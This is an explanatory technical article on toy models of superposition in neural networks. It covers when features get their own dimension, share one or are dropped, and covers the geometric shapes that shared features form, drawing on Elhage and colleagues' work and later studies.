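# How training arranges features in toy models of superposition, and whether it creates them

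## What is a toy model of superposition, and what could it mean for one to create a feature?

A toy model of superposition is a very small neural network that must pass many quantities through a layer with too few dimensions to hold them separately, and then rebuild them. It comes from interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do. Some neurons in an image classifier are monosemantic, meaning that they respond to one recognisable thing, such as a dog's snout, while others are polysemantic and respond to several unrelated things. One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles to each other. This is hard to verify in a large network because nobody has the true list of its features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage,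 Hume and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard avoided this problem by training small networks on synthetic data whose features they had chosen in advance.

These networks are so small that anyone can read every weight before and after training. After training, some features have a dimension to themselves, some share one, and some have disappeared. Did training create this arrangement, or select it from what was already present in the random starting weights? For these networks the question is fairly precise, but only once "feature" is defined.

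### The network and its data

The input is a list x of n numbers, and each number x_i is one input feature. Each x_i is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A feature is therefore active with probability p = 1 − S. With twenty features and S = 0.9, an input has on average two active features and eighteen zeros. The sparsity imitates real data, where most patches of an image contain no dog's head and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the uniform distribution is an arbitrary choice.

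A matrix W with m rows and n columns compresses the input x into a hidden layer h = Wx, where m is smaller than n. Column W_i is the feature direction of feature i. A feature active at strength x_i adds x_i times W_i to the hidden layer, and h is the sum of these contributions. An m-dimensional space can contain at most m mutually perpendicular directions. Because n is larger than m, some columns must either be zero or not be perpendicular to each other.

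The network then tries to recover the input by running the same matrix backwards:

x' = ReLU(W^T h + b)

Here W^T is W with its rows and columns swapped, b is a list of n adjustable constants (the biases), and ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Using one matrix for both steps removes any doubt about which hidden direction belongs to which feature. Written out for a single feature i, the number that goes into the ReLU is

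||W_i||^2 x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i

The first term is the true signal, scaled by the squared length of the feature's direction. The sum in the middle is interference, the false signal that every other active feature adds in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with W_i. A feature adds nothing if its direction is perpendicular to W_i, raises the output if it points partly the same way, and lowers the output if it points partly the opposite way.

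All those inner products together form the Gram matrix, W^T W, a table with one row and one column per feature. Its diagonal holds the squared lengths and its other entries hold the overlaps. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give a small example with five concepts in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors point to the corners of an equilateral triangle in one plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to that plane. The Gram matrix is

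```
           rock   paper  sciss.  heads  tails
rock         1    -1/2    -1/2     0      0
paper      -1/2     1     -1/2     0      0
scissors   -1/2   -1/2      1      0      0
heads        0      0       0      1     -1
tails        0      0       0     -1      1
```

The zeros show that the hand-game features never disturb the coin features. Inside each group everything interferes, and the interference is all negative.

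Since x' = ReLU(W^T W x + b), the weights affect the output only through the Gram matrix W^T W. This matrix omits only the overall orientation of W's columns, which doesn't affect the output for any input because rotating all the columns together preserves their lengths and overlaps.

For a feature with no direction, the best available guess is its average value, p/2, which a positive bias supplies. A negative bias can remove small positive interference from a feature's output. For example, if two directions of unit length overlap by 0.2, full activity in one feature adds 0.2 to the other's output, and a bias of −0.2 brings that back to zero. But the same bias reduces a true signal of 1 to 0.8 and eliminates true signals below 0.2. Elhage and colleagues found that their trained networks partly make up for this loss with longer feature directions.

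Training means adjusting W and b in many small steps, from random starting values, so as to reduce the loss:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)^2

This is the squared reconstruction error, summed over inputs and features, with each feature's error multiplied by its importance I_i. Importance represents how much a feature matters to a task. For example, floppy ears matter a good deal to a network that has to tell dog breeds apart. The experimenter sets both I_i and S, and training does not change them.

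### Linear output against ReLU output

Elhage and colleagues trained two versions of this network, identical except that one has no ReLU. They used n = 20 features, m = 5 hidden dimensions and importances I_i = 0.7^i, so each feature counts 70 per cent as much as the one before it. The sixth feature counts about 17 per cent as much as the first, and the twentieth about a thousandth as much.

Whatever the sparsity, the linear version represents the five most important features in perpendicular directions, each at full length, and discards the other fifteen. Its Gram matrix has ones on the diagonal for those five and zeros everywhere else. The biases are zero for the five and equal to the average value for the rest. This is essentially principal component analysis, the standard method for compressing data linearly. The result is not bad by the measure the network is trained on, because the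 top five features carry 83 per cent of the total importance.

With dense data, where every feature is always active, the ReLU version does exactly the same. As the features become sparser, the network begins to represent more than five of them. At first it sets pairs of the less important features in opposite directions along a shared dimension (antipodal pairs), while the most important keep dimensions of their own. At high sparsity, even the most important features share dimensions, the geometry becomes more complicated, and negative biases appear. A larger network with 80 features, 20 dimensions and importances of 0.9^i gave what looked like a rescaled copy of the same result. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each independently reproduced these basic findings, as described in comments published with the paper.

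Why should one small nonlinearity matter so much? For a slightly simplified linear network, Elhage and colleagues adapted a result by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli to show that the loss behaves like

Σ_i I_i (1 − ||W_i||^2)^2 + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j · W_i)^2

The left-hand sum falls as more features reach full length. The right-hand sum measures interference, and because it squares each overlap, negative overlaps increase the loss as much as positive ones. In a linear network, once every dimension is in use, the added interference always cancels the gain from representing an extra feature. A ReLU makes negative overlaps less harmful because it sets negative interference on inactive features to zero, and in sparse data nearly all features are inactive nearly all the time.

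An example with two features and one dimension shows the effect of the ReLU. If W = [1, −1], then h = x_1 − x_2. When only the first feature is active, at 0.8, the linear network returns (0.8, −0.8), a large error on the absent feature, while the ReLU network returns (0.8, 0), which is correct. The ReLU network makes errors only when both features are active. For example, inputs of 0.8 and 0.5 give h = 0.3 and an output of (0.3, 0), which is wrong for both features.

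In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse the same case for features that are either on or off. Even the best linear readout, with no constraint on its weights, explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. The ReLU readout explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, where p is the probability that a feature is on. This is about 95 per cent at p = 0.05 and approaches 100 per cent as p falls. So a linear test can miss much of the information that the hidden layer holds about both features.

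The contrast holds at a much larger scale than in the original experiments. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the ReLU version on 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active at a time, and varied the number of hidden dimensions, m. They counted represented features with a measure that ignores columns of near-zero length. The count exceeded m at every value of m they tested, which is impossible for a linear network, although many features still went unrepresented when m was small.

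### How much of a dimension a feature has

The length of W_i shows whether the network represents feature i at all. To show how much room the feature has, Elhage and colleagues defined its feature dimensionality:

D_i = ||W_i||^2 / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)^2

where Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature. The denominator projects every column, including W_i itself, onto the feature's own direction and adds up the squares, which gives a count of how many features are using that direction.

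Take three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The cosine of 120 degrees is −1/2, so each of the other two vectors contributes 1/4 to the denominator, and the vector itself contributes 1:

D_i = 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3

Three features with two-thirds of a dimension each add up to exactly the two dimensions of the plane. Each feature in an antipodal pair gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and a feature perpendicular to all the others gets 1. In the rock, paper, scissors and coin example, the five values add up to 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3, which is again the number of hidden dimensions.

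Scherlis and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied the same quantity, D_i, under the name "capacity" and showed that its total over all features cannot exceed the dimension of the hidden space. D_i is thus one feature's share of the available dimensions. It depends only on the lengths and overlaps of the feature vectors, so it can be computed from the Gram matrix alone.

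The formula gives 0/0 for a column of length zero, and a tiny column perpendicular to all the others would still score 1. In practice, dropped features score close to 0 because the represented features already fill the hidden space, so a short leftover column overlaps with long ones.

A large share of a dimension does not guarantee good recovery either. With the three vectors at 120 degrees and zero bias, D_i is 2/3 however many features are active. Shi and colleagues point out that a single active feature is recovered perfectly, because the false signals it produces in the other two outputs are negative and the ReLU removes them. If two features are active at equal strength, each is recovered at half strength. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the hidden layer is zero, so no decoder could distinguish the input from one with no active features.

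### What the word "feature" refers to

So far, "feature" has meant a coordinate of the input. The wider field uses the word much less consistently. Elhage and colleagues discussed three working definitions but did not claim to be sure of any of them.

"Toy Models of Superposition" considers three definitions of a feature. The first is any function of the input. The paper finds this too permissive, because "cat" and "car" seem like features in a way that "cat plus car" does not. The second is a property humans can interpret. This seemed too narrow, since a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on some chemical structure no human yet understands. The third is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curves qualify, because neurons that detect them appear repeatedly in vision networks above a certain size.

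They wrote the paper with this last definition in mind, though they said they were not overly attached to it. They admit that it is slightly circular, and a footnote adds the more practical problem that even arbitrarily large networks may keep a large fraction of their features in superposition. For any given feature, some network should be large enough to dedicate a neuron to it, but that is little help to someone studying a feature that has only ever appeared mixed with others.

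The circularity is not a problem in the toy model. Elhage and colleagues treat x as the neuron activations of an imagined larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. The coordinates x_i therefore satisfy the preferred definition by assumption, and the small network's task is to imitate the larger one with fewer neurons.

Later authors often use "feature" for something inside the network instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four current uses: single neurons, directions, the dictionary elements that a separate program called a sparse autoencoder extracts, and components of circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*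 (2025) traces much of the confusion to an old distinction in philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation (the thing in the head, or in the network) and its content (what it represents). A feature can mean either a direction, which is the vehicle, or a property of the input, which is the content, so "the network learned a new feature" can be true in one sense and false in the other.

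### Input feature, direction and arrangement

In the toy model, content and vehicle are easy to tell apart because each is written explicitly, the content as x_i and the vehicle as W_i. Guo and colleagues add a third item, the configuration of all the vectors. Training might be said to create any of these three.

Training does not create the input feature x_i. The experimenter's program generates x_i before W has any values, and keeps generating it whether or not the network represents it. If the network drops feature 12, its output stops depending on that feature, but the data still contains it.

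Whether training creates a feature's direction depends on what counts as the direction existing. Every direction in the hidden space is available from the start, because the space consists of all lists of m numbers. Each feature also has a particular direction from the start because, as Ivanov and colleagues note, random initial weights give every column of W a nonzero length with probability 1. Training turns these columns and stretches or shrinks them, but doesn't add any. Rotating all the columns together leaves the network's output unchanged, so a single column's direction affects the output only through its relation to the others.

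**The arrangement.** This is the pattern of lengths and overlaps in the Gram matrix, and it is the best candidate for something new. Random columns overlap haphazardly. In two or more dimensions, the probability that two of them start out exactly opposite is zero, yet antipodal pairs are common in trained networks. (In one dimension it is different. Two random numbers have opposite signs half the time, so training may have only the lengths left to adjust.)

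The data alone do not fully determine the arrangement. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, all 10,000 features have the same importance and the same probability of being active, but at small widths one group ends up with long columns and the other with columns of nearly zero length. Since the statistics of the data don't distinguish the two groups, chance must determine which group a feature ends up in, through either the starting weights or the sample of inputs the network was trained on.

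A random network can also be said to have superposition, since its columns overlap and outnumber its dimensions. Shi and colleagues use a stricter definition, which counts features as in superposition only if some decoder can also recover their values to a stated accuracy. Some untrained networks could meet even this definition. Results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that a suitable random matrix can preserve sparse inputs well enough for exact recovery, given enough dimensions and a decoder that solves a new optimisation problem for each input. The toy model instead decodes with W^T, a bias and a ReLU, which generally recover inputs poorly when W is random. Training may therefore work partly by putting information that was already in the hidden layer into a form this decoder can use.

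Researchers can inspect all three items directly at every step of the toy model's training. In a large trained network they can inspect hardly any of this directly, because they have to estimate the feature directions from the network's activity and usually do not know the input features either.

That is why such a small network has some bearing on an old dispute over whether anything new can be learned. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended radical concept nativism, the thesis that virtually all concepts expressed by single words are innate rather than learned. His opponents think experience can supply concepts that a mind did not have before. Neither side can examine a human mind before and after learning and compare the two states, but anyone can do that with a toy model. If training only selects among options that the initial weights had already fixed, the network improves without acquiring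 anything new, which is roughly how a nativist describes learning. If the final arrangement was absent at the start and formed in response to the data, the nativist has to explain why it does not count as new, perhaps by denying that a concept could be an arrangement of directions. The input features are not evidence for either side, since the experimenter supplied them.

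## When does a feature get a dimension of its own, share one, or get none?

A toy network with more features than dimensions can give a feature its own dimension, have it share a dimension with others, or leave it out. Training searches for the combination with the lowest loss. Elhage and colleagues describe that loss as a balance between interference and feature benefit, the error the network avoids by representing a feature. Much of what determines which outcome a feature gets can be worked out using school algebra and only a few features.

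### Why a linear network never gains by sharing

In the linear network the balance never favours superposition. Two features in one dimension are enough to see why (own calculation). Give them importances 1 and I, and write u and v for the squared lengths of their directions. The approximate loss that Elhage and colleagues adapted from Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli then becomes

(1 − u)^2 + I(1 − v)^2 + (1 + I)uv

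Suppose the network represents only the first feature, so that u = 1, v = 0 and the loss is I. Giving the second feature a short direction, with a small squared length v, reduces reconstruction error by about 2Iv and adds (1 + I)v of interference. The net change is (1 − I)v, so the loss rises whenever the second feature is less important than the first. If I is greater than 1, it is better to keep the second feature and drop the first, by the same argument. When the importances are unequal, the loss has no minimum with both lengths above zero.

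At I = 1 the formula simplifies to 1 + (1 − u − v)^2. Any division of one unit of squared length between the two features then gives the minimum loss of 1. Dropping one of them also gives a loss of 1, so sharing can't give a lower loss than dropping a feature.

Elhage and colleagues' conclusion still holds with more features. For equally important features with zero mean and equal variance, it follows from a bound that Shi and colleagues give. Any linear readout of n features from m dimensions leaves a total error of at least n − m times the variance of one feature. A network can reach that minimum by keeping m features and dropping the rest. If it instead represents all n at full length and reads them out with the same matrix, the total error is at least n(n − m)/m times that variance, however the network arranges them. For five features in two dimensions, that is at least 7.5 times the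 variance, compared with 3 times for dropping three features.

### What the ReLU changes

Consider an input in which only feature i is active, at strength x. In the ReLU network, the error on feature i itself is

I_i (x − ReLU(||W_i||^2 x + b_i))^2

and the error it causes on every other feature j is

I_j ReLU((W_i · W_j) x + b_j)^2

When the biases are zero, averaging over x, which is uniform between 0 and 1, turns the two expressions into I_i (1 − ||W_i||^2)^2 / 3 and I_j max(0, W_i · W_j)^2 / 3 (own calculation). Apart from the constant 1/3, this is the linear loss, except that negative overlaps add nothing to it.

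How much weight does this case carry in the full loss? Elhage and colleagues split the loss by the number of active features k:

L = Σ_k (1 − S)^k S^(n−k) L_k

Here L_k collects the errors on all inputs with exactly k active features. The empty input (k = 0) contributes only a penalty on positive biases. As the sparsity S approaches 1, the k = 0 and k = 1 terms dominate, and in the k = 1 term negative interference adds no error.

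That describes the limit as p approaches zero, and a model can be some way from that limit. With twenty features and p = 0.01, about 17 per cent of inputs have one active feature and under 2 per cent have more. At p = 0.1, about 61 per cent have two or more (own calculation). The single-feature analysis is still useful there because most of these coincidences are harmless. Elhage and colleagues found that features often interfere with only a few others. If feature 3 shares a dimension only with feature 8, it can be damaged only when both are active. At p = 0.1, feature 8 is active one time in ten when feature 3 is.

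### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case that allows all three outcomes has two features, with importances 1 and I, and one hidden dimension. Elhage and colleagues compared three natural choices of weights: W = [1, 0], which drops the second feature; W = [0, 1], which drops the first; and W = [1, −1], in which the two share the dimension as an antipodal pair. The losses below are my own calculations for these weights.

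If the network drops the second feature and outputs its average, the remaining error is the feature's variance. Since the mean of x^2 is p/3, the cost is

I(p/3 − p^2/4)

Dropping the first feature costs the same without the factor I.

The antipodal pair, with zero biases, makes no error unless both features are active, which happens with probability p^2. Both outputs then miss by the smaller of the two strengths, so inputs of 0.8 and 0.5 give two errors of 0.5. The average squared minimum of two uniform numbers is 1/6, so the pair costs

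p^2(1 + I)/6

A dropped feature causes an error every time it is active, which happens with probability p, but a paired feature causes one only when its partner is active too. For small p, the loss from dropping a feature is therefore roughly proportional to p, while the loss from pairing two features in one dimension is proportional to p^2, which is the main reason sparsity favours sharing.

At equal importance the pair wins when p^2/3 is less than p/3 − p^2/4, which means p below 4/7. With unequal importances it wins when I lies between 2p/(4 − 5p) and the reciprocal of that number:

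| Probability of being active, p | The pair wins for I between |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 and 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 and 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.057 and 17.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 and 197.5 |

At p = 0.1, the best network drops the second feature if its importance is below about 0.06, has the two features share the dimension if its importance is between about 0.06 and 17.5, and drops the first feature above that, leaving the dimension to the second. At p = 0.01, one feature has to be nearly two hundred times as important as the other before dropping the less important one is better than sharing. Above p = 4/7, sharing is never best, and the network keeps only the more important feature.

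The figure of 4/7 depends on the uniform distribution of strengths. Shi and colleagues work the same case for features that are only on or off, and find that pairing two features is better than dropping one when p is below 1/2. Their comparison network outputs zero for the dropped feature. If it outputs the average instead, as in the calculation above, the threshold falls to 1/3 (own calculation). On-off features are harder to pair because they cancel completely whenever both are on, whereas features of different strengths cancel only partly.

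### The published phase diagrams

Elhage and colleagues tested this case by training networks over a grid of settings. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied how often each feature was active, from always down to one input in a hundred. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the other nine. They coloured the point according to whether the networks left out the second feature, stored it in superposition or gave it the dimension to itself. Physicists draw similar charts, called phase diagrams, to show whether a substance is solid, liquid or gas at a given temperature and pressure.

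The trained networks and the formulas agreed on the main layout. Superposition requires sparse features, and how sparse they must be depends on their relative importance. By this report's calculation above, the pair should be the best of the three candidates at every importance in the plotted range once p is below 0.16.

Each point in such a diagram comes from networks trained separately, with p and I fixed throughout training. The diagrams therefore compare different networks at the end of training, even though most descriptions of these results say that a feature "moves" from dropped to shared as the data become sparser. They don't show whether features also jump between arrangements while a single network is training.

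Elhage and colleagues call the boundaries phase changes, in the loose sense of a discontinuous change. For the three candidates, they could show that the change is first-order, meaning that two loss curves cross and the best achievable loss has a kink where they meet. In the equal-importance case, the kink is at p = 4/7, where the rate at which the best loss rises with p drops from 8/21 to 1/21 (own calculation). But any comparison between a few fixed candidates produces such a kink, because it includes nothing in between. Finding out whether the real boundary is equally sharp requires a calculation with freely adjustable weights.

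### Three features in two dimensions

The second published case adds one feature and one dimension. Two features have importance 1, and the importance I of the third, "extra" feature varies. Elhage and colleagues compared four arrangements. In two of them, the network drops a feature, either the extra one or one of the others. In the other two, it keeps all three, either by pairing the extra feature with one of the others or by pairing the other two and giving the extra feature its own dimension. The comparison left out a fifth arrangement, in which all three features share the plane.

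The loss formulas from the two-feature case still apply, because a pair sharing one dimension does not affect a feature in a perpendicular one (own calculation). Pairing the extra feature with another gives a loss of p^2(1 + I)/6. Pairing the other two gives p^2/3, which is smaller when I exceeds 1. At p = 0.1, the extra feature is therefore not represented below an importance of about 0.06, as before. It shares a dimension from there up to 1 and has its own above 1.

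With two features in one dimension, the feature needed an importance of 17.5 to get a dimension of its own, because that meant dropping the only other feature. Here the network can make room by having two less important features share a dimension. So whether a feature gets its own dimension, shares one, or gets none depends on what the network can do with the remaining features, as well as on the feature's own importance and sparsity.

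### McGrath's exact solution

In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature network exactly, without biases. He treated the zeros in the data as a spike of probability at zero, and replaced the ReLU by integrating only over the inputs that make its argument positive. The average loss is then an ordinary integral for any pair of weights, so he could plot the whole loss surface without picking candidate weights in advance.

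Many of the minima he found resembled the three candidates but did not match them exactly. In the pair, for example, the stronger feature comes out too weak when both are active, and slightly longer directions partly correct for this. At equal importance and zero bias, the best squared length for the pair is 1 + p/(8 − 6p), which is 1.014 at p = 0.1 and 1.125 at p = 4/7 (own calculation). The correction lowers the loss by about 3 per cent at p = 4/7, and it raises the p at which the pair and dropping a feature have equal loss only from 0.57 to about 0.58.

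McGrath also found that, between some settings, the minimum moves smoothly through weight space as the sparsity changes. He says this explains a blurry region in the published diagram, around the point where the three outcomes meet. Some of the boundaries are therefore less abrupt than comparing fixed candidates suggests.

He also found a fourth kind of solution, in which both weights settle near 1/√2 with the same sign. This can happen when sparsity is low and both features are important. He called it the "confused feature" regime because the network outputs the same value for both features, the average of the two inputs. Elhage and colleagues had seen features merge in a similar way, but only when the features were correlated. They replied that they had not realised it could happen without correlation.

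The missing biases account for at least part of this (own calculation). With equal importances and no biases, dropping a feature gives a loss of p/3, because the network has to output zero for it. Averaging the two features gives p/3 − p^2/4, and the antipodal pair gives p^2/3. At p = 0.9 these losses are 0.30, 0.0975 and 0.27, so averaging is clearly the best of the three. Two features that are nearly always on share a large average value, and without a bias the network can only reproduce it through the weights. Restoring the bias lowers the loss from dropping a feature to 0.0975 as well, so averaging only ties. The confused solution is therefore real in the bias-free network, but at equal importance it has no advantage over dropping a feature in the network that Elhage and colleagues trained, which has biases.

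Some combinations of sparsity and importance produce two separate minima. McGrath adds that, near a boundary, training can lead to the better minimum from a considerably smaller region of starting points than to the worse one. Training may then end in the worse minimum, which is presumably why it helped to train ten networks per point and discard one. Shi and colleagues stress that a phase diagram made by training shows the solutions that training reached, which are not necessarily the best available.

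Features can also appear to share dimensions because training stopped too early. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the phase diagram with larger networks and included a control with twenty features and twenty dimensions, enough for each feature to have its own. After 1,500 training steps, about 8 per cent of features were still classed as superposed at a sparsity of 0.95, and about 82 per cent at a sparsity of 0.99. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension. A very sparse feature appears in few training batches, so its weights receive few corrections, and a number of steps that is enough for dense data can be too few for sparse data. This error is a problem because it exaggerates superposition at high sparsity, where the theory predicts it.

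As expected, in that study's networks with more features than dimensions, superposition became dominant at lower sparsity when there were more features per dimension. With eight features per dimension and a sparsity of 0.99, however, no feature counted as either dedicated or superposed. This apparent exception may be due as much to the study's cut-off as to the networks, because a feature needed a dimensionality of at least 0.1 to count as superposed, and with eight features per dimension the average can be at most 0.125.

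Architecture can also affect whether a feature gets its own dimension, shares one, or gets none. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) studied a network that divides its work among several subnetworks, called experts. It made a diagram of these outcomes for each expert and reported that the experts allocate features differently from an ordinary toy model.

### Dividing a fixed amount of capacity

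In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis and colleagues ask how a network should divide its capacity among any number of features, rather than comparing whole arrangements as in the small cases. A feature's capacity is its feature dimensionality, so the capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

A feature's gain is how much the loss falls when the feature gets slightly more capacity. In the best division of capacity, all features with partial shares have the same gain, because otherwise moving some capacity from one with a lower gain to one with a higher gain would reduce the loss. A feature gets a full dimension if its gain is above that common level even at a share of 1, and it gets nothing if its gain is below that level even at a share of 0.

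It makes sense to spread capacity across several features when each addition to a feature helps less than the last. When each addition helps more than the last, the best policy is to give one feature a full dimension before starting on another, so every feature ends up with a capacity of 0 or 1 and none gets a partial share.

To get exact numbers, Scherlis and colleagues used a different toy model, one that performs a calculation and does not try to recover its input. It has to output a single number, the weighted sum of squares Σ v_i x_i^2, using fewer squaring neurons than there are features. The coefficient v_i acts as the feature's importance. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the average loss is

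(k − 1) Σ_i (||W_i||^2 − v_i)^2 + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i · W_j)^2

Feature benefit and interference appear here again, along with a new quantity k, the kurtosis. This is the average of x^4, which is large when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. A normal distribution has k = 3, which gives the two sums equal weight, as in the linear network with equal importances, and sharing brings no gain. As k rises, the benefit gets more weight relative to the interference. Above 3, the returns to capacity diminish, and features of intermediate importance share dimensions. At 3 or below, the network keeps as many of the most important features as it has dimensions and ignores the rest.

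Sparsity raises k. For features that are zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform on an interval centred on zero, k is 9/(5p), so sharing becomes possible when p is below 0.6. This threshold is close to the 4/7 found for two features in one dimension, but the two models differ in many ways, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

In an example with six features and three dimensions, five of the features have coefficient 1 and p = 0.1, which makes k equal to 18. The formulas in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* then give the sixth feature no share of a dimension if its coefficient is below 0.18 and a full dimension if it is above about 2.1 (own calculation). Between these limits, its share rises smoothly. The upper limit never exceeds 2.5, however sparse the data become.

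Scherlis and colleagues ran the same test on the ReLU network of Elhage and colleagues and got a different result. Over a large range of settings, the varied feature's share stays close to 1/2, the value for an antipodal pair, rather than rising steadily with importance. With six features in three dimensions, a feature can remain in superposition even when it is orders of magnitude more important than the others, but this does not happen with six features in five dimensions.

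The two small cases above suggest why. Six features fit into three dimensions as three pairs, and giving one feature a dimension of its own would leave five features for the other two. The three-dimensional case therefore resembles two features in one dimension, where a feature had to be far more important than its partner to displace it. Six features in five dimensions need only one pair, and the network can make it from two unimportant features, as it does with three features in two dimensions.

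The rule about equal gains holds for both models because it requires only that extra capacity never hurts and that the network can divide capacity in any way within the limits. The thresholds and the smoothness of the transition depend on the model. Even changing the activation function alters some details of the diagrams.

### Ten thousand identical features

Antipodal pairs can fit at most 2m features into m dimensions without positive overlaps, and no other arrangement can fit more. A network that represents many more features than that therefore has some positive interference, which it has to filter with negative biases. Guo and colleagues studied this crowded regime in September 2026, with n = 10,000 equally important features and an average of E = 50 active at a time.

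Representing only as many features as there are dimensions is never the best choice for data this sparse. Guo and colleagues show this by adding one extra feature opposite an existing one. The benefit is of order p and the harm is of order p^2. Here p is 0.005, so the benefit is about 199 times the harm (own calculation). But as the network adds more features, each one is subject to the combined interference of all the others that are active.

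They answer by comparing the cost of a dropped feature with that of a represented one. A dropped feature costs its own variance, about p times the average squared strength of an active feature, whatever the width of the network. A represented feature costs an amount that grows with the number of active features but falls in proportion to 1/m, because directions in a wider space overlap less. Narrow networks should therefore drop features and wide ones should keep them all. The width at which the last features come in is of order

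E log(n/E)

For E = 50 and n = 10,000, this is about 265 (own calculation, using the natural logarithm). The formula omits a constant factor that depends on how the strengths vary, so only the rough size is meaningful. Guo and colleagues' plots show full representation at widths of 350 and above.

The transition comes at twice the width where a represented feature and a dropped one contribute the same loss. At that break-even width, representing another feature would give that feature the same loss as dropping it, but would also add interference to every feature already represented. The two-feature calculation has the same structure, since the pair's loss includes the effect of interference on both features.

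The trained networks split their features into a group with long directions and a group with near-zero ones only below the critical width; above it, there is a single group. Guo and colleagues call this a continuous phase transition because the fraction of represented features climbs gradually to 1 across trained networks of increasing width. Within each network, an individual feature is still either almost fully represented or hardly represented at all.

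The loss also behaves differently on either side of the critical width. Well below it, the loss comes mostly from the dropped features, so it rises in proportion to E and hardly depends on m. Well above it, the loss comes from interference, rises roughly with the square of E and falls in proportion to 1/m. Guo and colleagues' theory slightly overestimates the loss of a trained network because it treats interference as normally distributed noise, whereas training shapes the overlaps so that large positive interference is rarer than in a normal distribution.

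Training also fails to find the best bias for their dropped features. The best bias is the feature's average value, but the trained bias usually ends up negative. Once it is below zero, the output is stuck at zero and the loss has no gradient to raise the bias again. At this sparsity, this adds only about 0.4 per cent to the loss the feature would cause anyway (own calculation).

When some features are active more often than others, the rarer ones are the last to gain a direction, and the network must be wider to represent every feature. The frequent features also take up a larger share of the dimensions. This holds when the frequencies are moderately unequal. If they fall off steeply enough, represented and dropped features no longer form two distinct groups, and the lengths of their vectors range continuously from long to short.

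In the experiments with identical features, every column starts training at length 1, including those that later shrink to nearly zero. Guo and colleagues repeated several settings with ten random seeds, and the fraction of features represented varied too little to see in their plots. The width and the data therefore determine quite precisely how many features the model represents, but not which ones.

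## What shapes do features that share dimensions settle into, and why?

Networks that represent the same number of features can arrange the features' directions differently. Elhage and colleagues examined these arrangements in networks with n = 400 features and m = 30 hidden dimensions. The features were independent, equally important and equally sparse, so nothing in the data favoured one grouping over another.

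*Toy Models of Superposition* trained networks at many levels of sparsity and added up the squared lengths of the columns of W for each network. A feature's column has a squared length near 1 if the network represents the feature and near 0 if it drops it, so the sum is roughly the number of represented features. Dividing m, the number of hidden dimensions, by this sum gives the number of dimensions per represented feature.

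As the features become sparser, the ratio of hidden dimensions to represented features falls, with plateaus near 1 and 1/2. With 30 hidden dimensions, these plateaus correspond to about 30 and 60 represented features. At the second plateau, the features form antipodal pairs, one pair to each dimension. The size of the network hardly affects the ratio. Doubling the hidden dimensions doubles the number of represented features, and the total number of features, n, makes no difference as long as it is much larger than the number of hidden dimensions, m.

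The average hides further structure, which appears when each feature's dimensionality D_i is plotted separately. The values gather at a few fractions, and each fraction belongs to a particular shape:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | D_i | Overlaps of one direction with the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | three of −0.33 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | two of −0.5 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | one of −1 |
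| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | two of 0.31, two of −0.81 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | two of 0.33, two of 0.14, one of −0.33, two of −0.80 |

I calculated the overlaps myself, for directions of length 1. A square antiprism is a cube with one face turned by 45 degrees relative to the opposite face. There is also a cluster at 0, for dropped features, but none at 1. Elhage and colleagues attribute the lack of a cluster at 1 to the dense data on which dedicated dimensions would occur. When features are dense and identical, all 30-dimensional subspaces of the input work equally well, so training does not favor those that line up with individual features.

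The last column suggests why the plateau at 1/2 is so wide. Tetrahedra, triangles and antipodal pairs contain only negative overlaps, and antipodal pairs hold the most features per dimension of the three. Packing features any more tightly creates positive overlaps, which the ReLU cannot remove by itself.

### Points on a sphere

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, a classic puzzle about how equal electric charges spread out over the surface of a sphere. Elhage and colleagues traced the likeness to the loss on inputs with one active feature. If a fixed number of features have directions of length 1, the others have length 0, and the biases are zero, only the interference part of that loss still depends on the arrangement. It is proportional to

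Σ_{i≠j} max(0, W_i · W_j)^2

Each feature's direction is a point on a sphere, and points that crowd together raise the loss. Two directions stop adding to the loss once they are at least 90 degrees apart, whereas like charges repel each other at any distance.

Eight features in three dimensions show the effect of the repulsion. As Ivanov and colleagues point out, a cube and a square antiprism both give each feature 3/8 of a dimension, so dimensionality alone does not distinguish them. In a cube, each corner overlaps three neighbours by 1/3, and the squares of its positive overlaps sum to 0.33. Turning one face by 45 degrees, without changing the height, makes an antiprism and lowers that sum to 0.26 (own calculation). The square antiprism is the Thomson solution for eight charges and the shape that appears in the trained networks.

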